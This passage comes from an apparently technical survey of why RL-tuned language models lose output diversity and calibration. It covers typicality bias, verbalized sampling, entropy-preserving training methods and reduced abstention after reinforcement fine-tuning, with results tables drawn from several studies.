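The second term uses the base model's log-probability as a measure of how familiar the text is, and *α* is the strength of the bias. The full model also has a noise term, which cancels out when comparing responses to one prompt. Putting this reward into the KL-regularised optimum gives:

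*π*\*(*y*) ∝ *π*_ref(*y*)^*γ*·exp(*r*_true(*y*)/*β*), with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

With *α* = 0, equally useful answers keep the relative odds they had in the base model. A positive *α* shifts probability towards the likelier ones. If three equally useful jokes start at 60%, 30% and 10% and *γ* is 2, they end at 78%, 20% and 2%, and entropy drops from 0.90 to 0.59 nats. The effect resembles sampling at a lower temperature, but training builds it into the policy.

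To estimate *α*, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the response with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

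Each standard deviation of extra typicality multiplied the odds of winning the comparison by 1.42 to 1.47. The chance of winning was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in typicality was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. When the team used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, *α* was a little lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Clear, complete and well-organised answers may be more helpful and more probable under a base model, so *α* probably reflects some real usefulness. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports a weaker test. Across five base models and four preference datasets, the preferred response was more probable than the rejected one in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs, where chance is 50%. This test didn't match the responses on quality, and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one dataset.

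The estimate also can't be used directly in the formula, because the team measured *α* against the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. With *β* = 0.1, inserting 0.57 without converting the units gives an exponent of 6.7. Converting them first gives 1.03 for a 200-token response, which hardly changes the distribution's shape.

The bias could still affect the choice between a conventional answer and an unusual one. An odds ratio of 1.42 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.35. At *β* = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the more typical response by about 33. So the data support a preference for typical text strong enough to affect training, but they don't establish how much of the narrowing in real chat models comes from this preference.

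More preference data wouldn't remove this bias, because a perfectly accurate reward model would reproduce it.

### How much variety can a different prompt recover?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training, which they call verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. Even if a model keeps giving the same joke when asked for one, its most likely list of five may still be varied.

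They tested it on poems, stories and jokes with several commercial and open models, collecting 30 responses per prompt under each method. The scores below measure differences in meaning, with a maximum of 100.

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

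Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for a list of responses with their probabilities, raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Asking for a list without probabilities accounted for 89% of the improvement on jokes, 66% on poems and 59% on stories. Human raters saw a similar pattern for jokes, but for stories they saw almost no improvement until the prompt also asked for probabilities.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that verbalized sampling has no general advantage over a plain request for all possible answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, the original verbalized-sampling prompt reached 89.3% coverage with Llama 8B and 77.6% with GPT-4o, while the plain request reached 92.4% and 92.8%. Much of the gap may be because the original prompt put its instructions in a system message and the plain request didn't. When both versions used the ordinary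 prompt, adding probabilities raised coverage by 1.4 points for Llama and lowered it by 5.7 for GPT-4o.

The base model for the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 had a diversity score of 22.5%. After SFT and DPO, asking for one response at a time gave only 5.3%, while verbalized sampling gave about 15%. *Verbalized Sampling* describes this as recovering 66.8% of the base model's diversity, but that figure includes the 5.3% that remained with direct prompting. Verbalized sampling restored 9.7 of the 17.2 points lost in training, or 56%.

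So a user could still get over half of the missing variety by asking differently. This fits the evidence from pass@*k* that some solutions become rare under RL without vanishing. But the prompt may not restore the base model's own distribution. The paper proves that a list with probabilities can represent that distribution, but a model might fill the list with something else.

Some direct evidence on this comes from a toy question, naming a US state. The team compared the models' answers with how often each state appears in a large web corpus, which stood in for the undisclosed pretraining data. For GPT-4.1, the KL divergence from the corpus was 0.54 when the team asked for one state at a time, 0.44 for a list and 0.14 for a list with probabilities. So the probabilities the model stated contained some information about frequency that repeated sampling had not revealed.

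Verbalized sampling had no comparable effect on refusals. On 353 harmful requests to six models, refusal rates were 98.2% with direct prompting and 97.5% with verbalized sampling, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The models still refused, but in varied ways. This would be expected if refusal is a learned response to a type of request, while the loss of variety in jokes mostly reflects which of many acceptable answers the model gives first.

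### What the different causes imply about goals

A chat model's narrow outputs can come from SFT, from the reward or from the update rule, and each calls for a different test. The test for SFT is to compare the base model with the checkpoint saved just before preference training. If that checkpoint's outputs have already lost their variety, neither the reward model nor the RL algorithm caused the loss. By this test, most of the loss in Olmo 3 came from SFT, at least in the versions that went through SFT.

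The reward causes narrowing if the highest-scoring policy is itself narrow. Typicality bias has this effect, as does any consistent preference for one style. In that case, changing the preference data or the reward model should restore variety, but using a more careful optimiser should not.

The update rule is responsible when the policy narrows among answers that receive equal reward, as when it drifts between equally correct maths solutions. Such ties are rare in RLHF, so this cause is hard to isolate. One could create ties by giving every response above a quality threshold the same reward. If outputs then stayed varied, the reward model's fine distinctions probably caused the earlier narrowing. If outputs still narrowed, the update rule would be the more likely cause, provided the threshold didn't exclude the unusual answers.

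None of these causes requires the model to have a goal. SFT can make a hedge or a standard joke likely by imitation, and the update rule can drop a good answer by chance. Typicality bias comes closest to teaching avoidance, because it penalises unusual text even when raters consider it equally correct. But the penalty depends on how probable the text is under the base model, so it would discourage an odd wording of a well-known fact more than a fluently worded misconception. A model trying to avoid errors should do the reverse.

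## What do entropy-preserving changes to training achieve?

Changes that preserve entropy during RL usually keep more variety in a model's answers, and some improve accuracy by a few percentage points, but several can destabilise training. They can also be used to test the statistical explanation of narrowing, because most of them change only how training responds to the checker's grades, not the grades themselves. If the model then keeps correct answers that ordinary RL makes rare, the update rule is a likely cause of the narrowing.

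### Adding a term to the objective

The oldest remedy adds *α*·*H* to the objective, where *H* is policy entropy and *α* is a weight, which rewards a spread-out policy. A KL penalty opposes narrowing less directly. According to a summary of *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui and colleagues found both methods ineffective. Petrenko and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a KL penalty also limits how much the policy can learn.

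The weight on the entropy bonus is hard to choose. He et al. found that a large weight makes entropy rise rapidly and a small one has no effect. The choice is difficult partly because the bonus rewards spreading probability over nonsense as much as keeping a second good method.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a weight of 0.01. After about 400 steps, entropy surged and the responses became much longer. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was still 47.8%, against 45.5% for GRPO, but the team picked each run's best checkpoint using those same benchmarks, which may have hidden the damage. Pass@32 was lower than GRPO's on all four benchmarks where they measured it, including AIME 2024 (50.1% against 59.8%). The AIME figures for this method may be unreliable, because its pass@16 is below its pass@8, which can't happen if both come from the same samples. Still, the results suggest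 that a model can have much more token entropy and find fewer solutions.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* tested an adaptive entropy bonus from He and colleagues, which applies only while entropy is below a target. Its weight goes up after each step below the target and down after each step above it. The target was 0.366 nats, apparently the model's entropy before training. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose throughout and ended at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for GRPO.

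### Moving the clipping limits

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, a change called clip-higher. A token with a probability of 5% can then rise to 6.4%, instead of 6%, before clipping stops the increase. This should help preserve entropy, because Park and colleagues found that the upper limit lowers it. Xu and colleagues checked token by token and found that the updates the upper limit blocked would mostly have raised entropy, while those the lower limit blocked would mostly have reduced it.

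Clip-higher has no target entropy, so nothing stops entropy from rising too far. Petrenko and colleagues saw entropy rise uncontrollably in some DAPO runs. The run in which correcting rounding errors turned a collapse into a rapid rise also used DAPO, so the same setting can produce opposite results in different software. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, extra updates from each batch made entropy fall faster with the standard clipping limits and rise faster with clip-higher. Clip-higher has no effect when there is only one update per batch.

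Petrenko and colleagues' method, ADAPO, adjusts the upper clipping limit to keep entropy near its initial value. It multiplies the limit by 1.05 when entropy is below that value and by 0.95 when above, keeping the limit between 0.2 and 0.32. In their tests, ADAPO held entropy steady and scored higher than DAPO.

### Leaving out a few influential updates

Cui and colleagues' two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, act on the few tokens with the highest covariance values. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes how they select these tokens. Clip-Cov randomly picks a few whose values lie in a chosen high range and removes them from the update. KL-Cov ranks all tokens by covariance and applies a KL penalty only to those at the top.

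The documentation of verl, an open-source RL library that includes Cui and colleagues' code, gives their results for two Qwen2.5 models. The averages cover seven maths benchmarks, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | 7B average | 32B average | 32B MATH500 | 32B AIME 2024 | 32B AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 84.2 | 21.8 | 16.2 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 77.2 | 35.6 | 22.3 |
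| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 87.0 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 84.6 | 36.8 | 30.8 |

The averages differ from the plain means of the seven scores, which put Clip-Cov ahead of KL-Cov at 7B, 41.7% to 41.1%. Both still beat GRPO by a similar margin. About two-thirds of KL-Cov's improvement at 32B comes from the two small AIME sets. Clip-higher also improved on AIME at 32B but lost 7 points on MATH500.

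Other teams' results range from a clear gain to none. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Clip-Cov averaged 50.7%, 5.2 points above GRPO. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model and found a gain of only 1 point over three benchmarks, from 47.2% to 48.2%. *What Broke & Why* reports a run with a tool-using model in which earlier attempts to control entropy had failed. With Clip-Cov, which removed only 0.02% of the tokens, entropy drifted only from about 0.73 to 0.64.

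Training with Clip-Cov can also fail badly. In Yu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter run, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. Their main results give 72.8% for the same checkpoint before the failure, a difference they don't explain. Once nearly every response fails and the advantages are zero, the covariance values are also close to zero, so Clip-Cov finds almost no updates to remove. Removing updates couldn't supply the missing reward signal anyway. Yu and colleagues made only one such run, which shows that Clip-Cov didn't prevent or reverse the breakdown, but not that it caused it.

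Li and colleagues saw a milder problem in longer training. After 300,000 training samples, entropy under Clip-Cov rose out of control. Accuracy on MATH500 then fell from 79.7% to 77.5%, although accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 14.2% to 15.0%.

### Does it matter which updates are removed?

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* includes a control for Clip-Cov. The control removes the updates for a small random set of tokens with positive advantages (tokens from above-average responses), whereas Clip-Cov chooses tokens by covariance. The table compares the control with other versions of the same training, all starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy is the average over 64 attempts per problem. The accuracy and first pass@64 columns average five maths benchmarks, and the last column covers MATH500 alone.

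| Training | Entropy (nats) | Accuracy (%) | Pass@64 (%) | MATH500 pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4 | 68.4 | 95.6 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 90.8 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 96.8 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 92.8 |
| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 94.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 95.8 |
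| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 93.6 |
| Random positive-advantage tokens removed | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 | 93.8 |
| No negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 | 91.0 |
| No positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 96.0 |

The random control, Clip-Cov and GRPO with four updates had nearly the same accuracy, at 44.88%, 44.96% and 44.99%. On pass@64, the control achieved about 40% of Clip-Cov's improvement over GRPO. Three AIME problems account for about three-quarters of the remaining gap, so the gap is weak evidence that choosing tokens by covariance is better. The control also preserved less entropy than Clip-Cov. A fairer comparison would remove enough random tokens to match Clip-Cov's entropy.

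The two methods probably act on different kinds of tokens. Clip-Cov mostly removes updates that would make improbable tokens in wrong answers even less probable, while the random control removes updates that reinforce tokens in better answers. Narrowing slowed with both, as the covariance formula predicts, since both kinds of update can lower entropy.

Making only one update per batch kept pass@64 above GRPO's usual level without treating any tokens specially. Differences between the remedies are hard to interpret at this scale because one AIME problem changes the five-benchmark average by 0.7 points. KL-Cov and an adaptive bonus with a lower target of 0.2 nats ended with almost the same entropy, 0.197 nats, but KL-Cov scored 74.4% on pass@64 and the adaptive bonus scored 72.1%.

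Preserving entropy also reduced the accuracy gains on a task outside the training data. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, GRPO with four updates raised accuracy from 3.6% to 12.4%, but Clip-Cov reached only 7.9% and the adaptive bonus 6.3%. Models trained with these two methods had pass@64 scores close to GRPO's, so they could solve nearly as many problems within 64 attempts but succeeded less often on each attempt.

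### Steering entropy towards a target

Petrenko and colleagues' other method, REPO, changes the advantages. It subtracts a term proportional to how far the token's log-probability lies above the average at that position. The version they tested, REPO-R, replaces the advantage *A* with:

*A* − *ζ*·|*A*|·(log *π* + *H*)

Suppose *ζ* is 0.05 and a token's log-probability is 3 nats below average. If the token appears in a correct response with an advantage of +1, REPO-R raises its advantage to +1.15. If it appears in a wrong response with an advantage of −1, REPO-R raises its advantage to −0.85. REPO-R therefore reinforces rare tokens more in correct responses and penalizes them less in wrong ones. The program doubles *ζ* when entropy is below its initial value and halves it when entropy is above, and it can change the sign of *ζ* if entropy keeps rising.

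REPO needs only the probability of the sampled token, whereas an exact entropy bonus needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which takes a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large. A second version, REPO-D, is mathematically an entropy bonus estimated from samples. In practice, REPO-D differs from an ordinary bonus mainly in that its strength adjusts automatically.

REPO-R scored higher than GRPO and kept entropy steady. However, Petrenko and colleagues got their best results on AppWorld, 79% on the normal test and 71% on the harder one, with RLOO, an algorithm with no explicit entropy control. They ran it with one update per batch and their more precise number format.

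Xu and colleagues also found that one update per batch is a strong baseline. Their method, on-policy entropy flow optimization (OPEFO), estimates how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy. If the decreases add up to *D* and the increases to *I*, it computes:

*λ* = (*D* − *I*)/(*D* + *I*)

It then multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + *λ* and the entropy-lowering ones by 1 − *λ*. With *D* = 3 and *I* = 1, *λ* is 0.5, so both totals become 1.5 and their effects on entropy cancel.

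Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.4% when trained with OPEFO and 45.5% with standard GRPO, which used eight updates per batch. GRPO with a single update per batch reached 50.1%, even though its entropy collapsed almost completely. It therefore achieved most of OPEFO's improvement over standard GRPO without preserving entropy, although it also used a higher learning rate. On AIME 2024, pass@64 was 68.4% for OPEFO and 66.5% for single-update GRPO, a difference of less than one problem.

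The average *λ* during training was only 0.001, so OPEFO typically changed the weights by about 0.1%. Such a small correction can balance the totals because the increases and decreases already nearly cancel. In principle, this makes OPEFO an unusually clean test of entropy, since it changes little else about an update. But a version with *λ* fixed at 0.001 averaged 49.8%, slightly below single-update GRPO. Xu and colleagues call the fixed version an improvement because their comparison labels standard GRPO's 45.5% as the single-update result. OPEFO's extra 2.3 points would have to come from small variations in *λ* over time, unless they are due to chance, which is a serious possibility.

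Li and colleagues control entropy by choosing which responses to train on. Their method, Entrocraft, sets a target range for entropy that can change during training. It discards all responses with positive advantages when entropy is below the range, discards those with negative advantages when entropy is above it, and keeps every response when entropy is within it.

A fixed entropy target of 0.5 became unstable after about 200,000 training samples. By then the model answered most problems correctly, so few wrong responses were left to train on when entropy needed to rise. Lowering the target steadily from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 worked better, which fits Petrenko and colleagues' finding that entropy matters more during training than at the end.

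With GRPO, Entrocraft raised average accuracy over three benchmarks from 47.2% to 53.5%, and pass@32 from 74.0% to 78.2%. The gains were smaller with another algorithm, GSPO, where accuracy rose from 47.4% to 49.8% and pass@32 from 72.0% to 75.7%. Much of the difference in accuracy gains comes from AMC, a set of 40 competition problems, where Entrocraft raised GRPO's accuracy by 7.6 points but lowered GSPO's by 1.6. In longer training with GRPO, Entrocraft's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 13.1% after 100,000 samples to 16.2% after 400,000, while plain GRPO's fell from 9.9% to 9.4%.

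### Rewarding different answers

Token entropy is only a proxy for the variety developers want, so Song and colleagues rewarded variety in final answers directly. One of their bonuses is 1/√*N*, where *N* is how often the model has already given that answer to that question during training. This bonus helped the model solve more training problems but didn't reliably improve test scores. Song and colleagues suspect that it made the model keep returning to answers already known to be wrong.

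Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus until the model has given it four times and a penalty after that. If all responses in a group are correct, the program switches the bonus off so that it doesn't penalise the model for repeating a correct answer. A second method penalises each response according to how many others in the same group give the same answer, regardless of the answers given earlier in training. On average over three runs, both methods beat GRPO at nearly every *k* from 1 to 32.

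The group penalty mainly changed the model's answers to problems it hadn't solved. In groups of eight responses, the number of different answers rose from 4.8 to 5.4 for unsolved problems but stayed at 2.3 for solved ones. Average token entropy rose from 0.095 to 0.125 nats, mostly because of wrong responses. The method therefore makes the model try more answers when it is failing, but it doesn't encourage different ways of reaching the same correct answer. It also works only where a program can tell whether two answers are the same.

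Inverse probability scaling, which Sinha and colleagues tested on a grid, also favours rarer outcomes. The effect follows from their equation for the odds between two outcomes. If *m* different answers are correct and each earns 1/*p*, where *p* is its probability, the average reward is *m*, and the equation becomes:

d/d*t* log(*pᵢ*/*pⱼ*) = −*m*(*pᵢ* − *pⱼ*)

The odds of a more common correct answer over a rarer one now fall until all *m* correct answers are equally likely. For two correct answers at 30% and 10%, the log of these odds falls at a rate of 0.4, whereas with ordinary rewards it would rise at 0.12. But rare outcomes get very large rewards. If the checker wrongly accepts an answer that appears 1% of the time, it gets a reward of 100. The method also needs a way to sort responses into outcomes, which is easy on a grid but harder for essays or proofs.

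### Do the remedies support the statistical explanation?

The best evidence comes from correct answers that ordinary RL made rare. On MATH500, GRPO with four updates per batch lowered pass@64 from 95.6% to 90.8%, so the model failed to solve 24 more of the 500 problems than before training. After training with Clip-Cov instead, pass@64 was 95.8%. On Minerva, it was 60.3% before training, 55.5% after GRPO and 62.5% after Clip-Cov. Both runs used the same checker, starting model and training problems, so the reward alone doesn't explain the solutions lost under GRPO.

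Preserving entropy did not prevent every such loss. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, pass@64 fell from 80.5% to 70.4% with GRPO, 69.1% with Clip-Cov, and 66.2% with Clip-higher, even though Clip-higher preserved much more entropy. Something other than low entropy must therefore have caused at least part of that loss. All the training was on maths, which may have taught the model to treat other requests like maths problems.

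Training without positive advantages tests the idea of learned avoidance more directly, because the model learns only from responses that scored below average, and so training directly discourages failures without directly rewarding successes. This version had the highest entropy in the comparison, 0.88 nats, and its pass@64 on MATH500 was 96.0%, slightly above the untrained model's. Training without negative advantages had the lowest entropy, 0.015 nats. If learning to avoid failure caused the narrowing, the version without positive advantages should have narrowed sharply. Penalising common mistakes moves probability to other answers, so a model can become less likely to repeat an error and more varied at the same time.

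That result is evidence against failure avoidance as the main cause of low entropy, but not against other learned rules. For example, a model could learn to give varied answers to maths problems and still decline questions it would probably get wrong, and measuring entropy over ordinary maths responses would not reveal this.

The remedies also change what the model can learn. If some updates that lower entropy also train the model to avoid doubtful answers, removing them would weaken both the narrowing and the avoidance. This objection applies to Clip-Cov, which probably removes penalties on improbable tokens in wrong answers. It applies less to the random control, which removes reinforcement from better answers but still recovered part of the lost pass@64. Entrocraft is harder to interpret because it discards whole sets of right or wrong responses. Song and colleagues' bonuses and inverse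 probability scaling change the effective reward, so their success doesn't isolate the effect of entropy.

Several of these studies measured pass@*k*, which can detect rare correct answers, but Cui and colleagues reported only accuracy in their seven-benchmark comparison. Higher accuracy could mean that the model found new solutions in training or that it used familiar ones more often. In Yu and colleagues' count of solution strategies, Clip-Cov kept a little more breadth than GRPO, but they trained each model only once. The evidence therefore supports a statistical cause for some of the lost variety in maths, but does not show how much of that variety the remedies recover.

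None of these studies measured hedging, abstention or answers to questions that can't be settled from the information given. The closest evidence is on calibration, from *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, which compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong responses. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap, so the model also became more certain of its mistakes. An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.001 reduced this effect, and a weight of 0.002 reduced it further. A negative weight, which speeds up collapse, made it worse. Faster collapse therefore made the model favour its wrong answers more strongly rather than avoid them.

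Researchers could use saved checkpoints from these experiments to test hedging and abstention. They could give the GRPO, Clip-Cov and random-control models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, with the same prompt and the option to say "I don't know". If collapse alone makes models abstain more, the GRPO model should abstain more often than the other two wherever abstaining was already its most likely response. If all three abstain equally often on the same questions despite their different entropies, something other than collapse must determine when they abstain.

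## What do RL-tuned models do when they are unsure?

When a model doesn't know the answer to a question, entropy collapse should make it commit to its most likely guess. If the model has instead learned to avoid probable errors, it should abstain more often.

### Opposite predictions

Suppose a model answers a question with A in 40% of samples, B in 25%, C in 20% and "I don't know" in the other 15%. Suppose also that it is well calibrated, so that on questions like this one, A, B and C are each right as often as the model gives them. A simple way to imitate collapse is to raise each probability to the power 2.5 and rescale the results to add up to 1. A then rises to 64%, while B falls to 20%, C to 11% and "I don't know" to 5%.

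The chance that a sampled reply is correct rises from 26% to 33%, but the model's computed confidence rises faster. It now gives A a probability of 64%, although A is still right only 40% of the time.

If "I don't know" had started as the most likely reply, at 40%, the same sharpening would have raised it to 64%. It only has to be more probable than each individual answer, so its share can grow even when the answers combined are more probable. Collapse therefore increases abstention only on questions where abstaining was already the model's most common reply.

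A model that avoided likely errors would abstain more on this question, because its best guess is wrong 60% of the time, and would keep answering questions it knew. A fall in abstention would therefore be evidence against error avoidance as the explanation, but it wouldn't prove that entropy collapse was responsible, because a reward can also discourage "I don't know" directly.

### Can one temperature undo the change?

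Early evidence from RLHF fits simple sharpening. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) checked the calibration of a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model's probabilities were badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three evaluations.

A temperature of 2.5 raises each probability to the power 0.4 before rescaling. In the example above, it would turn 64%, 20%, 11% and 5% back into the original 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%. Temperature applies the same rule to every distribution and never changes the order of the answers. If RLHF had mainly taught the model to hold back on questions it would probably get wrong, easy and hard questions would have needed different corrections.

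This quick calibration experiment didn't measure abstention. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive RL might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) later reported that GPT-4's token probabilities were less well calibrated than the confidence percentages it stated, even after the researchers fitted a temperature.

Raising the temperature also doesn't restore hedged wording. Even at the highest temperatures available, the models in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used phrases that express certainty more often than phrases that express doubt. Sharpening therefore explains the change in token probabilities better than it explains the lack of hedging.

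Some of the tendency to pick one of the available answers predates RL. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" and gave the questions to models with no RL training. Even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose that option too rarely, and showing it 20 worked examples didn't help. Sharpening would make that choice even rarer.

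### Confidence after training on checkable answers

Studies of RLVR find the predicted gap between confidence and accuracy. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This error can shrink just because accuracy has risen, so Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also calculated it using only the groups where confidence was higher than accuracy.

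When Qwen3-8B was trained with GRPO on maths problems, its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Its overconfidence error grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

A shift from wrong responses to right ones can't account for such a large rise. Even if the model had started out 0.15 more confident in right responses than in wrong ones, a large gap given the small variance, accuracy would have to rise by 67 percentage points to lift average confidence by 0.10. The model must have become more confident in individual responses, including many of the wrong ones, since the average is above 0.98.

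Ma and colleagues define confidence as the probability of the whole response, but that is close to zero for a long solution, so the 0.88 they report probably measures something narrower, such as the probability of the final answer. They also claim on theoretical grounds that maximising accuracy without an entropy term must put all the probability on one response, but Dymetman's point about mixtures of correct answers contradicts this.

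Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, studied the confidence a model states in its reply. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence.

On the training task, ordinary RL raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and reduced calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, while calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The apparent improvement in calibration on the training task therefore came from more accurate answers rather than less confident claims.

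The RL-tuned model appears to have claimed almost 100% confidence in every answer. Its accuracy and calibration error add up to 1.00 on both the training task and the other datasets, as they would if it always stated full confidence. For the base model, both sums are about 0.93.

The model's stated confidence scored 0.50 at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is no better than chance. The probability of its answer tokens scored 0.72 on the training task and 0.60 elsewhere, although these probabilities were also far too high. The model's token probabilities therefore still carried some information about likely errors after training, but its stated confidence didn't reflect it.

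A model with low entropy isn't necessarily overconfident, since it can give the same well-calibrated estimate every time. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell, and set the reward to the log of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Training with GRPO resulted in a calibration error of 0.29, while training with PPO or RLOO resulted in an error of 0.04 or below.

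The difference came from GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and half the responses in a group predict 70% while the other half predict 90%. The 90% prediction gets a slightly higher reward than the 70% prediction when the event happens and a much lower one when it doesn't. Without the division, its average advantage is −0.08. With the division, its advantage is +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, which averages to 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4.

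When Bereket and Leskovec removed the division, GRPO's error also fell to 0.04. The division is therefore a third cause of overconfidence, separate from sharpening and any learned attitude to error. Ordinary RLVR doesn't reward stated probabilities, so this result doesn't explain why Damani and colleagues' model stated confidence near 100%.

Commercial-style chat models show a similar pattern, though their training combines several methods. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions before and after instruction training. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1 points.

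They also showed each instruction-trained model a possible answer, either as its own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. Since the answers were identical, the difference can't come from how probable their wording was. One would expect the opposite from a model trained to be wary of its own mistakes.

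### Does uncertainty about meaning survive?

Collapse could remove variation in wording but leave a model just as uncertain about the answer. Phan (2026), an independent researcher, proposes in *Uncertainty Collapse in Post-Trained Language Models* that this happens when models invent facts. In this account, an opening such as "The study was published in 2019" makes every later token more predictable without resolving whether the study exists. Token entropy would fall while semantic entropy stayed high, and each new sample could contain a different invention. Phan describes the core predictions as untested.

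Farquhar and colleagues' cancer-drug example shows that the two kinds of entropy can separate in this way, but not whether RL usually separates them. The closest evidence on that question is in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence.

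Across more than 650 evaluations, base models were nearly always well calibrated by this measure when they answered directly. Many models with further training were poorly calibrated, and most of those were overconfident. In the overconfident models, the largest group of answers with the same meaning made up too much of the sample, so on many questions the answers varied too little in meaning as well as in wording. This is evidence against a general rule that semantic entropy stays high, though it could still be high when a model invents a citation or a date.

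Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training objective. If a base model puts 70% of its probability on an answer that is right 60% of the time, it can predict text better by lowering that probability, so training tends to correct the error. Training to maximise a reward doesn't provide this correction. In one family of models based on Mistral-7B, the version with only supervised fine-tuning stayed fairly well calibrated, while the version also trained with DPO did not. The entropy curves come from sampling-based RL rather than DPO, so this comparison supports the argument about objectives more than any claim about collapse.

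When the further-trained models reasoned step by step, they were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on harder maths problems. On GSM8K, the most common answer was usually right, but its lead over the other answers was smaller than its accuracy justified.

Sampling repeatedly from one prompt may also miss some uncertainty. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rewording a question changed the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version. A model can therefore look certain under each wording but give different answers to different wordings.

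### Fewer admissions of ignorance

Models usually abstain less often after RL that rewards only correct answers. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used PPO to train four models on about 40,000 maths problems. They gave the models unanswerable questions and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. All four models refused less often after RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of word problems with missing or contradictory information before RL and 8% afterwards.

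Sharpening alone could produce a fall of that size. If the model had a 30% chance of refusing each question and a 70% chance of giving one particular answer, raising the probabilities to the power 2.9 and renormalizing would reduce refusals to 8%. But if it always refused 30% of the questions and never refused the others, sharpening would not change the refusal rate. Shi and colleagues report only overall rates, which don't distinguish these cases.

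A second version of the training replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for refusing them. The table gives refusal rates on two sets of unanswerable problems and accuracy on answerable competition problems from AMC 2023, all in per cent.

| Model | Word problems, ordinary RL | Word problems, 10% unanswerable | Factual, ordinary RL | Factual, 10% unanswerable | AMC accuracy, ordinary RL | AMC accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
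|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 81 | 1 | 94 | 55 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 85 | 9 | 99 | 57 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 4 | 16 | 35 | 57 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 79 | 1 | 70 | 15 | 12 |

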